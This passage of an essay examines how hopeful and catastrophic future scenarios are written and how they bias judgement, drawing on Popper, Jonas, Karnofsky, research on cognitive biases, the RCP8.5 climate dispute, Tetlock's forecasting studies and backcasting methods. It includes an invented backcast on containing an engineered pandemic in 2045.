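Someone might reject everything in Jonas and Dupuy and still think that detailed good futures are dangerous. Popper gave the classic reasons in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and reality in society*, which *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reproduces in full. He begins with a fair account of the opposing view, which is that rational action needs an aim, and people can't tell whether a partial aim is worth pursuing until they know the final one. On this view, politicians must draw up a blueprint of the ideal state before they do anything else. Popper found this argument convincing and attractive, and therefore all the more dangerous.

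One of Karl Popper's objections to rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint is that nobody knows enough to draw one. Mechanical engineers can design a whole factory on paper because they have already made their mistakes on smaller machines, but nobody has comparable experience of rebuilding societies. He also objects that the planners end up suppressing criticism they need. Rebuilding a society causes years of great hardship, so they have to ignore many complaints. When they suppress the unreasonable ones, they also suppress the reasonable ones, which were their only means of finding out that the plan was failing.

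The work would also outlast the people who began it. If their successors want a different ideal, the earlier sacrifices may have been for nothing, and some of the steps may have led away from the new goal. Popper adds that no rational method can settle disagreements about the ideal state, so the planners end up settling them by force. People can agree much more easily that somebody is suffering, and a democracy can work on that by compromise. This is close to Jonas's first premise, but oddly, Popper used it to defend democracy, while Jonas came to doubt whether democracy was capable of the task.

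Popper does not say that ideals are useless or impossible to achieve. In this lecture, given during the Second World War, he said that creating institutions to prevent armed aggression between states was "not even a very difficult problem". He also accepts that a piecemeal reformer may have a blueprint of society in mind. In *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, Afisi (2020) describes Popper as someone who valued bold new theories but urged caution in action. On that view, writing a hopeful scenario does little harm, and the danger comes when somebody with power tries to impose it on a whole society.

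A hopeful scenario can also describe a direction, or a range of acceptable futures, instead of one finished ideal. If the goal is that no child dies of malaria, health workers could use nets, drugs, vaccines or some mixture, and change methods along the way. If the government abandons the programme halfway, the nets it has already handed out still protect the children who sleep under them, whereas a half-built ideal state may help no one or even do harm. This reply therefore answers Popper's objections about changing goals and wasted sacrifices, as long as the early steps are worth taking even if nobody takes the later ones.

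Allowing a wider range of futures doesn't remove the need to decide which ones are acceptable. Some people would include a future in which parents choose their children's genes, because they value the freedom to choose. Jonas feared that genetic engineering could damage what makes us human, and would probably exclude it. Widening the range only postpones that argument, because the range still needs a limit.

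Jonas helps to show a weakness in Popper's method. Piecemeal reform works because the mistakes are small. Popper says that if a new insurance scheme or court fails, the damage isn't great and readjustment isn't very difficult. That is true of insurance, but a society can't readjust after a mistake that kills everyone. Small steps can also add up to a sweeping change that no one planned, and Jonas thought this was happening in industrial societies. Piecemeal reformers therefore need some protection against fatal mistakes, and they would benefit from some idea of where all the small steps are leading.

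### Why utopias put readers off

Even a harmless utopia may fail because nobody wants to live in it. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky looked for serious work on what a much better world would be like and found mostly literary criticism. He also went to the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where a common reason people gave for attending was that it was close by, and much of the discussion was about dystopias.

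Karnofsky also showed several hundred people short descriptions of utopias, some from existing writings and some newly written. None averaged 4 or higher on a 5-point scale. In the most popular one, everybody could afford everything and people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. A version built around government scored very badly, although the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. It is hard to say how bad these scores are without knowing how a plain description of ordinary life today would have scored.

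Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, uniform and alien. They sound dull because the writer has removed conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction, their jokes and even their friendships from facing difficulties. They sound uniform because a writer who describes daily life has to pick a particular way of living, which then seems to apply to everyone. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so a very different world always seems to be missing something.

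B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* shows the problem. Members of its planned community work four hours a day, choose their own jobs and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement, but he still pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. The community also raises children collectively and treats saying thank you as taboo, which makes it start to resemble *Brave New World*.

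Karnofsky sees a dilemma in describing utopia. A concrete description puts readers off. A vaguer one avoids some of this problem, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework, where people can leave any community they dislike and start their own. But readers find such a world hard to picture, and it doesn't move them much.

Karnofsky concludes that the problem is in describing utopias, and that a much better world is still possible. Most people from a thousand years ago would probably find a description of our world horrifying, yet Karnofsky thinks it is much better than theirs. So the fact that a future sounds alien is poor evidence against it. Uniformity, however, can be a real fault in the society described. For example, a taboo on thanking people would be unpleasant however well Skinner wrote about it.

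Dullness can also be a real fault in a hopeful scenario. Bloch hoped that technology would remove drudgery until people's jobs and hobbies became the same thing. Jonas objected that people in such a world would know that their work didn't matter and that they could do it badly, or not at all, without harming anyone. Better writing couldn't fix that problem, because Bloch would have to explain what people could do there that somebody else needed.

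Karnofsky's follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, offers a framework for getting around these problems. In *icely's shortform*, icely summarises it as a spectrum from today's world with a few specific changes to radically different ones. Many hopeful scenarios are close to today's world. People still quarrel and pay taxes in a world that can vaccinate its health workers within a hundred days, and a writer can describe that world's factories and treaties in detail without telling anybody how to live. The dilemma is much harder to escape for writers who want to describe life in the distant future, when almost everything may have changed.

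### How much risk is a better future worth?

Refusing a technology can also do permanent harm, so it isn't a safe choice that can always be undone. If a new treatment would cure most fatal diseases and a government delays it for twenty years, approving it later won't bring back the people who died in the meantime.

This doesn't refute Jonas, because his rule distinguishes losing everything from losing something. Humanity goes on after the delay, however terrible it was for the people who died. But Jonas and those who go by expected value disagree sharply about whether that difference justifies an absolute ban.

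Suppose a technology has a probability *p* of ending humanity, and otherwise makes the whole future better by a fraction *g*. If the future without the technology is worth 1, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*). This is more than 1 whenever *p* is less than *g*/(1 + *g*).

| Improvement if it works | Extinction risk that expected value would accept | Extinction risk that Jonas would accept |
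|---|---|---|
| 1% | just under 1% | none |
| 10% | about 9% | none |
| 100% | just under 50% | none |

Many people would be appalled by the last row, in which somebody risks the whole world on a coin toss because the prize is slightly better than double. But Jonas's column is also strange, because it rules out a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction even when the benefit is enormous.

In practice, the two views often agree, because people rarely have to choose between acting now and never acting. Suppose an action would make the future 10% better but carries a 5% risk of destroying all its value. If the future is worth 1 without the action, going ahead now is worth 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. If twenty years of testing would cut the risk to 1%, waiting is worth about 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, minus the value lost to the delay. That loss is only about 0.0002 if humanity has ten thousand years ahead of it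 and the value is spread evenly over them. Both Jonas and someone who maximises expected value would therefore decline to go ahead now.

They disagree once the testing is over and the last 1% of risk can't be removed. The calculation then favors going ahead, but Jonas still says no. People who care mostly about those alive today might have rejected even the delay, because they give great weight to the deaths during those twenty years. A dying patient and someone thinking about the next ten thousand years can agree on every probability and still want the government to do opposite things.

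## How does a one-sided set of scenarios distort judgement?

There are no agreed probabilities for most questions about the distant future, so people estimate them, and they tend to rely on what they can picture. Someone who has read nine detailed accounts of a disaster and one vague account of success will picture the disaster far more easily, whatever its real probability, and so will tend to judge it more likely.

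Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s, mostly with students and mostly with one imagined event at a time. Applying their results to a whole set of scenarios is reasonable but partly a guess.

### Why an imagined event seems more likely

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe one of the original tests, in which people said whether R is more often the first or the third letter of English words. More than two thirds chose the first. R is more often the third, but people find it much easier to search their memory for words that begin with R. The heuristic works when common things are also easy to recall, and it fails when something other than frequency,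 such as a well-told story, makes an example easy to recall.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an event once is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They knew the exercise was hypothetical, but those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

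In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game (a prestigious match after the regular season), but the two groups didn't differ in the season record they predicted. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined event, but imagining it had the same effect without an explanation.

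In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers then tested whether imagining also affected behaviour, using householders in Arizona, where cable television was about to go on sale. They told one group about its advantages and asked the other to imagine enjoying those advantages at home. When the company later offered subscriptions, about 47% of the people who had imagined having cable signed up, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard the information.

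The cable study is impressive because people spent their own money, but it is weaker evidence about judgements of probability, since imagining an evening of films may only have made cable more attractive. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) similarly reports that people who mentally simulate an option become more likely to choose it. It warns policymakers that their own simulations could push them towards one option, and adds that the effect of simulating several options is not yet known.

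Psychologists disagree about why imagining has this effect. If the cause is how easily an outcome comes to mind, then struggling to imagine it should weaken the effect. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve recalled more examples but rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because the last few were so hard to recall. By the same logic, a writer who spends weeks trying to think of a way for things to go well might become more pessimistic.

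Ease may not be the whole explanation, though. *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2026) studied people imagining how events in their past could have gone differently, and found that difficulty didn't determine how plausible the alternatives seemed. Other psychologists have suggested that people who imagine an event have to treat it as true for a while, during which they interpret the evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. If so, even a scenario that was hard to write could make its author overconfident.

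### Why detail convinces people

Adding details to a story usually makes it easier to picture, but can never make it more probable. An earthquake that causes a flood is one way to have a flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. In symbols, P(A and B) is never greater than P(B). Judging the combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

The most famous example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly. The error came from how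 well the feminist detail fitted the character.

A detail can also be convincing because it supplies a cause. Of 115 students, 58% thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, because age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

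In the experiments closest to scenario writing, people rated the probability of events in the following year on a nine-point scale. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
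| 115 participants at a forecasting congress | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two suspend relations: 0.47% |

The figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating the average. Most people at the congress analysed the future for a living, and many had used scenarios in their work. Even so, the average estimate was more than three times as high among those who read about Poland as among those who read only about the break in relations.

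No forecaster contradicted themselves, because none saw both versions. The experiment also can't show which group's estimate was closer to the truth. Perhaps the forecasters who read only about the break in relations had forgotten about Poland and guessed too low. If so, the story included a real danger they had missed, and the sensible response would have been to raise both estimates. But the two groups' estimates can't both be right, because the added clause raised the estimate for an event it should have made less likely.

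Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect would be if its cause happened than to ask how likely both are to happen. As an invented example, suppose an invasion has a 4% chance of happening and, if it does, relations have a 10% chance of breaking down. The chance of both is 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.4%. Someone who has just read about the invasion will probably start from 10% and not lower it enough.

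They identify a second problem, which particularly affects plans. A plan can succeed through a series of steps that each look likely, but fail in many ways that each look unlikely. A story of success therefore seems more probable than failure even when the two are equally likely. This bias can make a hopeful scenario too convincing, but also a disaster scenario that requires a long series of things to go wrong in a particular order.

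Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading".

### When people picture only success

People also make this mistake when they imagine the scenarios themselves. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56. Their average estimate if everything went as badly as it possibly could was 49 days.

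In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested an obvious remedy, which is to make people write down how the work could go wrong. Some participants described a pessimistic scenario, either alone or with an optimistic one, before predicting when they would finish. The pessimistic scenarios had almost no effect on these predictions, even when the participants themselves found them plausible. However, people did pay attention to the pessimistic scenario when they predicted how long somebody else would take.

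A balanced set of scenarios is of little use if its readers ignore half of it. A ministry could commission an excellent account of how its vaccine platform might fail and still use the original delivery date. Asking another ministry to predict the date might work better.

It is less clear how this applies to people who study catastrophic risk. They seldom predict when they will finish their own tasks, and in that respect they resemble the outside observers, who took the pessimistic scenarios seriously. Somebody who has spent ten years on a particular plan to prevent a catastrophe is more like the students.

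### When the worst case becomes the expected case

Climate research provides the best-known example of the opposite error. In the 2010s, climate scientists relied heavily on four greenhouse gas pathways as inputs to their climate models. They named each pathway after the extra heating it would produce by 2100, so RCP8.5, the highest, corresponds to 8.5 watts per square metre. Its designers assumed a large population, slow technical progress and enormous growth in coal use.

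RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four that assumed no policies to limit climate change. Researchers who wanted to show what such policies could achieve needed a no-policy scenario for comparison, and RCP8.5 was the one available. Its emissions were near the top of the range found in other studies that assumed no climate policy, but many papers and news reports called it "business as usual", which readers took to mean the future they should expect. Readers would have been much less likely to make this mistake if the set had included a no-policy pathway with mid-range emissions.

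Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued against presenting RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario, as the most likely outcome in a *Nature* commentary titled *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. RCP8.5 led to almost 5 °C of warming by 2100 and required coal use to rise about fivefold, while they thought existing policies pointed to around 3 °C. They wanted researchers to keep studying extreme cases, but feared that exaggerating the expected warming could make people think the problem was already beyond solving.

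Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and argued that the pathway was also a good match for the period up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that the pathway's fossil-fuel emissions already exceeded real-world ones.

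RCP8.5 is easier to defend as a test of extreme warming. The climate might be more sensitive than the central estimates, or thawing ground and dying forests might release a great deal of carbon. Either could produce very high temperatures with lower emissions than the pathway assumes. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall may reasonably want to know what happens at 4.5 °C, even if nobody expects coal use to grow fivefold. But the engineer shouldn't present 4.5 °C as the warming expected under current policies.

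Hausfather and Peters have mostly won the dispute over emissions. The IPCC's 2021 report described the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios as low, given recent developments in the energy sector. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, consider the old high emission levels implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends, and their new high scenario has lower emissions. Researchers in 2026 therefore still have a bad case to study. But a large body of published research uses the older pathway, so anyone who relies on that research has to check which scenario it used.

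The warnings may have caused some of the change, if frightening projections helped persuade governments to subsidise wind and solar power. Jonas would have called that a successful prophecy. But it doesn't excuse labelling a pathway without climate policy "business as usual", because that pathway became a worse description of the expected future as governments adopted more climate policies.

The episode also differs from the experiments on imagination. A bad label and a gap in the set of scenarios are enough to mislead people about RCP8.5, even if they never picture it vividly.

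### Why more scenarios can make forecasts worse

If people picture too few futures, asking them to picture more seems a natural remedy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this remedy on political experts as part of a forecasting study that ran for almost twenty years. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the study's main result: the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, forecast better than the hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything.

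One exercise concerned the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 1.0, as they should. They then considered a larger number of more specific futures, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility between the two sides. The probabilities of these futures added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes.

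The exercise spoiled the arithmetic and also led the experts to raise their probabilities for events that never happened, according to Bryan Caplan's essay *Mind Wide Open*, which also covers a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the worst affected. They knew enough to find a plausible route to almost any outcome and were open-minded enough to take each one seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed most of the stories and roughly kept their original forecasts.

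People who run scenario exercises often finish by scaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. Scaling them didn't restore the foxes' earlier accuracy, and Collins reports that they ended up no better than the hedgehogs. An invented example suggests one reason. A forecaster thinks a province has a 30% chance of leaving its country, then writes six stories in which it leaves and two in which it stays.

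| | Number of stories | Probability given to each | Total | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province leaves | 6 | 10% | 60% | 43% |
| Province stays | 2 | 40% | 80% | 57% |

The probabilities add up to 140%, so the forecaster divides each by 1.4 to bring the total to 100%. The chance of leaving has still risen from 30% to 43%, without any new information about the province. If the forecaster had written six stories about staying and two about leaving, the estimate could easily have moved the other way. A one-sided set of scenarios can therefore bias a forecast even when the reader knows that probabilities must add up to 100%.

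Defenders of scenario planning can object that Tetlock tested it as a forecasting method, which isn't its main purpose. In the early 1970s, the oil company Shell wrote scenarios that ranged from oil producers restricting supply to growth continuing. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through something similar, which could help them even if they hadn't known how likely it was. This is a good reason to write scenarios, but a company with a limited budget may have to choose between preparing for an embargo and building another refinery, and then it needs at least a rough idea of how likely the embargo is.

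### What reduces the bias

Explaining the opposite possibility can undo some of the effect of explaining the first. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment by Craig Anderson in which participants saw made-up data on firefighters and explained why those who liked risk should do better, or worse, at the job. They still believed in the connection after learning that the data were fictional. Participants who then had to explain the opposite connection believed much less strongly in the original one, although they still leaned towards it. Explaining both possibilities before seeing any data worked equally well.

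The second explanation may not need to be the exact opposite of the first. Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative could make people consider other possibilities too. Far-fetched alternatives don't have this effect, so an analyst can't balance nine realistic disaster scenarios with one implausible utopia.

These results seem to conflict with those of Newby-Clark and colleagues, whose participants ignored their own pessimistic stories. The difference may be that few people have a personal stake in whether cautious firefighters do well. Wanting a particular result can also weaken a scenario's influence. Writing about a college football team winning an upcoming game changed the expectations of people who supported neither team, but fans still tended to expect the result they wanted.

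Litchfield and Fan found another drawback when they gave people a case about employees stealing from a chain of burger restaurants. Participants who wrote several explanations were more willing to delay action and look for information, but having several good explanations could also make people feel that they needed no more data. A report with twelve scenarios might similarly reassure a minister who still doesn't know which of them is likely.

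Forecasters can also train for the task. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers in a contest sponsored by the US intelligence services to receive either no training or about 45 minutes of training in using scenarios or reasoning about probability. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures and draw decision trees, but warned them against predicting too much change and letting probabilities add up to more than one. The probability course taught people to check how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

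Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course helped more. Mellers and colleagues scored each forecast by how far its probabilities were from what happened, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Among people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. But in the last week, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams, while teams with probability training scored 0.19.

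This is more encouraging than the Canadian exercise, perhaps because the course warned people about the mistake that Tetlock's experts had made. The benefits of probability training also seem to last. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments. But the questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and most had some precedent, unlike the question of whether a civilisation would survive inventing superintelligence.

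For questions like that, an analyst can at least write down a probability for each broad outcome before reading any stories, and keep a category for futures that nobody has thought of. If the probabilities change afterwards, the analyst should be able to name the fact or argument that changed them, because the number of stories about an outcome isn't a good reason to think it more likely.

Putting a probability on every route can also mislead readers. If there are eight separate ways to reach a good outcome, each with a 7% chance, together they make it 56% likely, but a reader who sees eight small numbers may conclude that it probably won't happen. Psychologists call this the unlikelihood effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely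 low estimates. Most readers may therefore not make this error, and printing the total beside the separate routes would be easy.

Another approach is to generate the set by rule, so that it doesn't depend on which futures the writers think of. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) object that a workshop usually produces only three to five stories, which tend to resemble futures its participants already find familiar. In their program, an analyst lists the actors, the possible events, and the drivers, meaning the factors that distinguish one future from another. The program then searches for every combination of drivers that a limited number of events could bring about, and writes one scenario for each. Stories that reach the same combination through different sequences of events count as one scenario, so a writer can't fill the set with small variations on one disaster.

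One test covered six countries as they stood at the start of 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or not, which allows 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. With a limit of five events, the program found eight reachable combinations. These put five of the 15 pairs at war, including all three pairs that did go to war by the start of 2026. A second test, on shipping routes, included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the production stops that followed in January 2024.

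The results are good for such a short list, but Abdelwahed and colleagues presumably knew about the wars when they wrote the rules. A fairer test would use events that haven't happened yet. The program is also designed not to rank its scenarios by likelihood. That stops familiar futures from crowding out the others, but it leaves the reader with eight stories and no probabilities, much like Tetlock's experts. The reader could easily assume each has a one-in-eight chance.

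A diverse set can still be one-sided, because the program separates futures only by the drivers it is given. In the war example, endings differ only in which countries are fighting, so a future in which two old enemies sign a treaty and open their border would count as the same scenario as one in which they haven't attacked each other yet.

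## How is a hopeful scenario built?

People can't always describe a good future when asked, even one they have spent their careers working towards. In the summer of 1963, economists met in Denmark for a week-long seminar on images of a disarmed world. Boulding later recalled a great deal of analysis and "not one word about what the future would look like". Decades later, nuclear policy experts at a workshop found it almost impossible to imagine a world without nuclear weapons, according to a 2025 essay from Arizona State University by Ed Finn, who helped to run the workshop. The UN climate negotiators that the researcher Manjana Milkoreit studied described success, at best, as a lower number for warming or carbon dioxide.

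Futures researchers have several methods for getting past this. Most come with success stories, usually told by the people who ran the exercise.

### Backcasting

Backcasting means choosing a desired end state and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. He drew on work from the 1970s by Amory Lovins, who wanted to know how a country could manage without fossil fuels or nuclear power. Forecasts were little help with that question, because extending the trends of the time would have projected more of both.

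*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The analyst first sets goals for the future and turns them into targets and constraints, such as a limit on pollution. The analyst then describes the present system and lists what planners can't control, such as population growth. Next, the analyst writes the scenario, including the intermediate conditions that connect the end state to the present. Finally, the analyst checks whether the scenario is physically possible, what side effects it would have and which policies it would need. If something doesn't fit, the analyst changes the scenario and checks again. Robinson didn't at first specify who should choose the goals, but in his later projects members of the public helped choose them.

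In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) imagined Denmark's Region of Zealand running entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. They ruled out imported wood and crops for fuel, because growing them could destroy forests or displace food elsewhere. The region used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008, and they projected that demand would reach 187 by 2050 without intervention. Local renewable sources could supply about 129. The region could therefore meet the goal only by using energy much more efficiently, which could bring demand down to 75. A planner who started from the number of possible wind farms instead of the goal might have treated efficiency as a useful extra.

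The region also had little formal authority over energy planning. Municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan, and a backcast doesn't give any of them a reason to do so.

### A worked example: stopping an engineered pandemic in 2045

This example and its numbers are invented. In 2045, somebody releases an engineered virus in a large city, and public health authorities stop the outbreak before it spreads beyond the region. The plan for stopping it has to work in poor countries and can't involve permanently tracking healthy people. It also can't rely on a vaccine, because the first doses might come too late.

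This end state implies a timetable. Suppose one person catches the virus on day 0 and the number of infected people doubles every four days. On day 28, 128 people will be infected, and on day 40, about 1,000. If a well-prepared city can trace and isolate the contacts of about 130 infected people, its teams must be working at full strength by day 28. That might allow 20 days to notice the outbreak, three to confirm it and tell other countries, and five to start the response. The remaining steps are then worked out backwards from the outbreak.

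1. In 2045, the city responds within five days. Nobody can train staff or ship in equipment that quickly, so the city must already have both. People who may have caught the virus also have to stay at home, which many can't afford unless the government pays their wages. This step fails if they don't trust the health authorities or don't believe the money will come.
2. By 2042, governments report outbreaks within three days. A country that announces an outbreak can lose its tourists and export orders overnight. If the virus looks engineered, the security services may also want to keep the evidence secret, and the government may fear that other countries will blame it. Health ministries therefore need an agreement to share medical information at once and leave the question of blame to a separate investigation. They also need an international fund that covers the losses. This step fails if donors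 lose interest in the fund, or if a government under suspicion says nothing.
3. By 2038, every large city can notice an unfamiliar disease within 20 days. Hospitals test patients whose severe illness nobody can explain, and laboratories check sewage for viruses they don't recognise. This step fails if 32 infected people are too few to notice in a city of millions, or if finance ministries cut the programme after a few quiet years.
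4. By 2034, there are enough laboratories and enough people to run them. Staff take years to train, so governments have to start paying for the extra places by about 2030. This step fails if the graduates leave for better-paid jobs abroad.
5. Between 2027 and 2030, a few neighbouring countries try a small version. They hold a joint drill every year, and outside observers time it and publish the results. This step fails if ministers refuse to let them publish a bad one. Before any of that, a single health ministry could go back over its last three outbreaks and count the days it took to notice, report and respond to each.

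Reading the steps forwards shows that the compensation fund comes too late. Cities would have the testing network by 2038, but the fund might not exist until 2042. Until then, a country that looked hard for outbreaks would find more of them and lose money on every one it announced, so its finance minister might well prefer not to look. The fund has to come before the network, perhaps as part of the small version in step 5.

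The plan is also sensitive to delay. If the city notices the outbreak eight days late, the response starts with 512 infected people, about four times as many as it can handle. A faster virus would be worse. If infections doubled every two days, 128 people would be infected by day 14, almost a week before anyone was due to notice. More staff in step 1 wouldn't fix that, so the writer would have to find a much faster way to detect outbreaks, bring vaccines back into the plan, or settle for a less ambitious end state.

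A backcast can also fail because the rest of the world changes. In *Backcasting as multi-scale governance tool*, van Vliet and Kok describe workshops on ten river basins in and around Europe that addressed this problem. Participants first developed four very different scenarios, then used them as settings for backcasts to look for robust actions. In the pandemic example, one setting might be a 2045 in which the great powers are close to war. The international fund would probably collapse, but trained laboratory staff and paid sick leave would still be useful, so they are good places to start.

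### What followed three Dutch backcasts

In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist (2007) used interviews and documents to study what three Dutch backcasting projects on food and farmland had led to five to ten years after they ended. This was an unusually long follow-up, but it wasn't independent, because Quist had worked on two of the projects.

One of the projects, from 1993 to 1996, concerned alternatives to meat. Scientists, companies and officials imagined protein foods that would have a twentieth of pork's environmental burden and replace 5% of Dutch meat consumption by 2005 and 40% by 2035. They narrowed 15 broad categories of protein source and technology to seven specific options. A larger research programme took up the subject in 1999, with 15 projects and about 3 million guilders from research councils, ministries and five companies. Three of the companies later left, for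 reasons such as takeovers and changes of strategy.

A project on combining farming with other land uses also led to much further work. The project on household food, one of Quist's own, led to very little. Even for the two projects that were more successful, the results were still confined to small niches when he examined them.

It is hard to say how much of this came from working backwards. The meat alternatives were already in the first proposal for the government programme that ran the project, and shops were selling more such products anyway. Quist found that projects did better when they had protection from senior people, an enthusiastic champion, money from the participants and a single vision, most of which would help any project. He calls the backward step the least developed part of the approach, and in the meat project he had difficulty separating backward reasoning from ordinary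 forward planning. A fair test would need similar projects with the same money and support but no backcast, which Quist did not have.

### Boulding's and Jungk's workshops

Planners can backcast alone, but Boulding's workshops on a world without weapons were for groups. According to Boulding's *Imagining a Nonviolent World*, participants first list their hopes, then imagine walking around in the future and draw what they see. In groups of four or five, they work out which economic and political institutions keep that world peaceful, and act out a scene from it without words. Finally, they "remember" how that world came about and make their promises.

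Boulding had collected the drawings for years from soldiers, diplomats, church groups, scholars and activists, and found the same bright, clean, green world of friendly local communities. The earlier *Image and action in peace building* reports that the imagery varied with the background of the group. Both findings could be true if people share a general idea of a pleasant life but differ over the details. But the drawings show little about how to get rid of an army.

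The remembered histories should fill this gap, but they can skip the difficult parts. In the prison session, participants dated a global ban on making and deploying nuclear weapons to 2001, and a Middle East peace treaty signed by every country in the world to 2006. Boulding doesn't explain what persuaded any government to agree. An analyst doing a backcast would have had to ask what made each event possible. But Boulding was asking people who had never planned anything of the kind to believe that change was possible, and interrupting them every few minutes might have made that harder. These workshops are therefore better suited to motivating people than to analysing a problem, and the evidence that they do motivate people comes from Boulding's own account.

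Robert Jungk, a writer and campaigner who wanted to take planning for the future away from political and business elites, developed "future workshops" for ordinary citizens. A group first complains freely about the present. It then imagines solutions without worrying about money, law or power, and only afterwards looks for parts of them that it could put into practice. Keeping criticism out of the middle phase stops the most sceptical participant from shutting down ideas early, but it also means that a group can grow fond of an idea long before anyone asks whether it would work.

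In a talk that The Good Men Project republished, a futures practitioner retold a story of the kind Jungk liked to use as evidence. Jungk held a workshop with young Germans whom a television station had picked through a competition. He had been told that they were deeply pessimistic, but in the workshop they came up with much more hopeful futures. When he asked why, one of them explained that they had been asked in the competition what future they expected, and in the workshop what future they wanted.

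This is a good story, but it doesn't show that the workshop made anybody more optimistic. The young people described the future they wanted, which they could have done without changing what they expected to happen.

Someone at the talk objected that emphasizing positive visions was "toxic positivity", meaning pressure to stay cheerful however bad things are. The speaker replied that good work on the future has to be brutally honest about present conditions, and that people who can't imagine a different future have no room to act. Jungk's opening phase, in which everyone complains, is one practical way to encourage that honesty.

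### Growing a future from something that exists

Scenario builders can also avoid starting from nothing by choosing something small that already works. Researchers on the Seeds of Good Anthropocenes project call such things "seeds". (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the age in which humans have changed the whole planet.) In workshops in southern Africa, they asked people to imagine a world where a seed had become completely normal.

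Suppose one city tests its sewage for viruses and publishes the results by district. If every city did this, house prices might fall wherever the readings were bad, and residents might demand that the results stay secret. Participants could then add another seed, such as a scheme that pays people to stay home when ill, and ask whether the two would work better together than alone. The resulting picture of a future society is harder to dismiss as fantasy because all its parts already exist somewhere.

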